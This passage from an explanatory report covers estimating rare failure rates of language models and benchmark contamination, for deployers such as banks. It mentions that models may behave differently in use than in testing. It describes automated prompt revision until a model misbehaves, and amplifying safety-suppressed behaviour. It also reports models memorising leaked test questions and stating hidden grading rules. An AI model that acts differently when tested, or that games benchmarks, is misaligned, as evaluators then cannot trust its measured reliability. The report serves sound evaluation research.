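| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, warn that near-perfect benchmark scores hide such differences. Their project page notes that GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro got perfect scores on AIME 2025, the mathematics contest. Even if its 30 problems were a random sample of similar problems, a single perfect run would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%.

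The calculation requires independent, representative trials. If a bank runs 300 requests ten times each, it has 3,000 results but may have learned about only 300 cases, which would raise the limit to about 1%. If foreign-language statements make up 5% of the bank's work and it leaves them out of the trials, the model could fail on all of them and still pass every trial. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same in use as in testing, which may not be true of newer models.

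The test cases therefore still have to represent a target population, even if the training data don't. A tester who doesn't define that population can report that a model passed 3,000 trials but can't estimate how often it will fail in use.

Zero failures also can't show whether a safety measure worked. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a model that developers might use to write code for checking secret passwords. It sometimes wrote a comparison whose running time can leak information about the secret. They trained a new version to avoid this, but 2,000 runs of either version typically produced no failures. They needed a few hundred thousand runs to confirm that the new version failed less often.

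### Targeted tests and how often failures occur

Testers often search for rare failures directly instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. They write hostile prompts, or have software revise a prompt repeatedly until the model misbehaves. This is by far the most efficient way to find out that a failure is possible, and a developer can then try to fix it.

Direct testing doesn't tell the developer how common a failure will be in use. Suppose testers write 2,000 hostile prompts and 100 of them get a dangerous answer, a rate of 5%. If one real request in 1,000 resembles those prompts, the model will give about 50 dangerous answers per million requests, but if one in 100,000 does, it will give about one per two million. The test result is the same in both cases, so the developer has to estimate the share of such requests from usage records or other evidence about real requests.

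Builders of fraud models face a similar problem when they discard most genuine payments, but they know what fraction they kept and can correct for the distortion. A tester who has revised a prompt 500 times has no such fraction to correct with, and an ordinary user may never write anything like the final version. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) adds that a search can also miss failures by trying the wrong inputs, so an unsuccessful search doesn't establish a low rate. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes the same objection, on the grounds that there are too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. The organisation wants methods that estimate the probability of a disaster without first finding an input that causes one.

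### Forecasting failures from smaller tests

Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect events that nobody observed in development to become prominent once millions of people use a model. Jones and colleagues tried to forecast such failures from small tests. A single answer shows only whether a model misbehaved that time. But the same query can produce many different answers, so the researchers estimated each query's probability of producing a bad one, even when that probability was tiny. Their method has three steps:

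1. Estimate this probability, *p*, for every query in the test.
2. Take the ten riskiest queries and convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Statistical theory suggests that, for the riskiest queries, this score rises roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of the number of queries increases.
3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 0.1% chance of a bad answer and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance. Extending the line gives about 5% for the riskiest of 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest of 100,000.

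The main experiment used prompts asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. This is an advantage because underestimates are the more dangerous error. But a factor of ten is a wide margin. A forecast of one in 10,000 would fall within it if the true probability were anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

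Jones and colleagues assumed that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* examines what happens when they don't. The forecast usually predicts too many failures, which is the safer error, but it can predict too few when the test set misses a rare kind of request that often causes failure. If one request in 50,000 is of that kind, a random test of 1,000 has only a 2% chance of including any. Forecasting lets a developer run fewer trials, but they still need a representative sample.

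Other methods make the failure common, measure it, and work back to the real rate. Reichherzer and colleagues use the difference between a model before safety training (*M*) and after it (*N*). For each possible next word, they calculate

new probability ∝ *M* × (*M* / *N*)^α

where α = −1 gives the safer model, α = 0 gives the original one, and higher values push the model further towards the behaviour that training suppressed. At α = 4.5, their password-checking model failed in 124 of 1,024 runs, or 12%. The logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly in a straight line as α decreased, and they could estimate its slope from the word probabilities in those 124 failures. If the logarithm fell by 1.7 for each unit of α, for instance, the rate for the safer model would be 12% × e^(−1.7 × 5.5), or about one in 95,000.

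Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of rates measured directly. The method needed up to about 1,000 labelled runs, while direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a similar method, which creates unsafe versions of a model and reweights the results. It matches direct measurement with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

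These methods suit developers much better than banks. Reichherzer and colleagues' method requires the full word probabilities from both versions of the model, which a bank using a commercial product will rarely have. It also estimates the failure rate for prompts that somebody has already chosen, so a bank would still need to know how often its staff or customers send such prompts.

### When the training data contain the test questions

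Training data should resemble the cases a model will handle but shouldn't include its test questions. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of questions it hasn't seen, and 30% of the test questions appeared in its training data with their answers. If it has memorised those answers, it will score 86%. The test is then easier than real use, where the model hasn't already learned the answers.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways that test questions get into training data. Developers who collect text from the web may pick up the test files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Collections of example answers may contain similar questions, and some developers add test questions deliberately to raise their scores. Searching the training text for exact matches misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders usually can't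 search it at all.

Outsiders can check a model by letting it keep writing after it has answered a test question. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) did this with four openly available base models, which have not had the later training on example answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write other questions from the same test, with answers, although none of them was in its input. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, including a spelling mistake in one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

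The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6 and from first place to last, while DeepSeek lost only 1.5 points. The lower figure probably understates ERNIE's ability, since ERNIE could have answered some of the leaked questions correctly anyway. The check can prove leakage but can't rule it out, because a model that reproduces nothing may still have seen the questions.

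Evaluators can also change the questions. The same paper tested two models on 89 familiar programming tasks and on versions with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 76% to 63%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 84% to 68%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks were harder. More direct evidence came from grading rules that the evaluators hide from the model. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated rules that it apparently could not have known, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

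Rewording test questions can change their difficulty, so a leakage check that relies on rewording has to be calibrated. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) found that models with no known leakage scored about 21 points lower on one benchmark's paraphrased questions because the paraphrases were harder. They therefore subtracted a clean model's drop from the drop of each model they tested. This method showed an average inflation of 19 points in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, and none in models trained only on legitimate practice questions. It missed models trained on the paraphrases themselves, which only newly written questions could expose.

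The method barely changed the ranking of 47 public models. The correlation between rankings on original and paraphrased questions was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. These models are older, from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and leakage had helped most of them about equally. A ranking changes only when some models have seen much more of the test than others, which would explain why none of the 47 fell from first to last as ERNIE did.

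A bank could still choose between models if leakage helped them all equally, but it could not tell whether a model makes few enough errors, because the measured error rate would be too low. For that decision, the bank should test on its own unpublished cases, as with the complaints model, and it must also keep those cases out of any data it lets the provider use for training.
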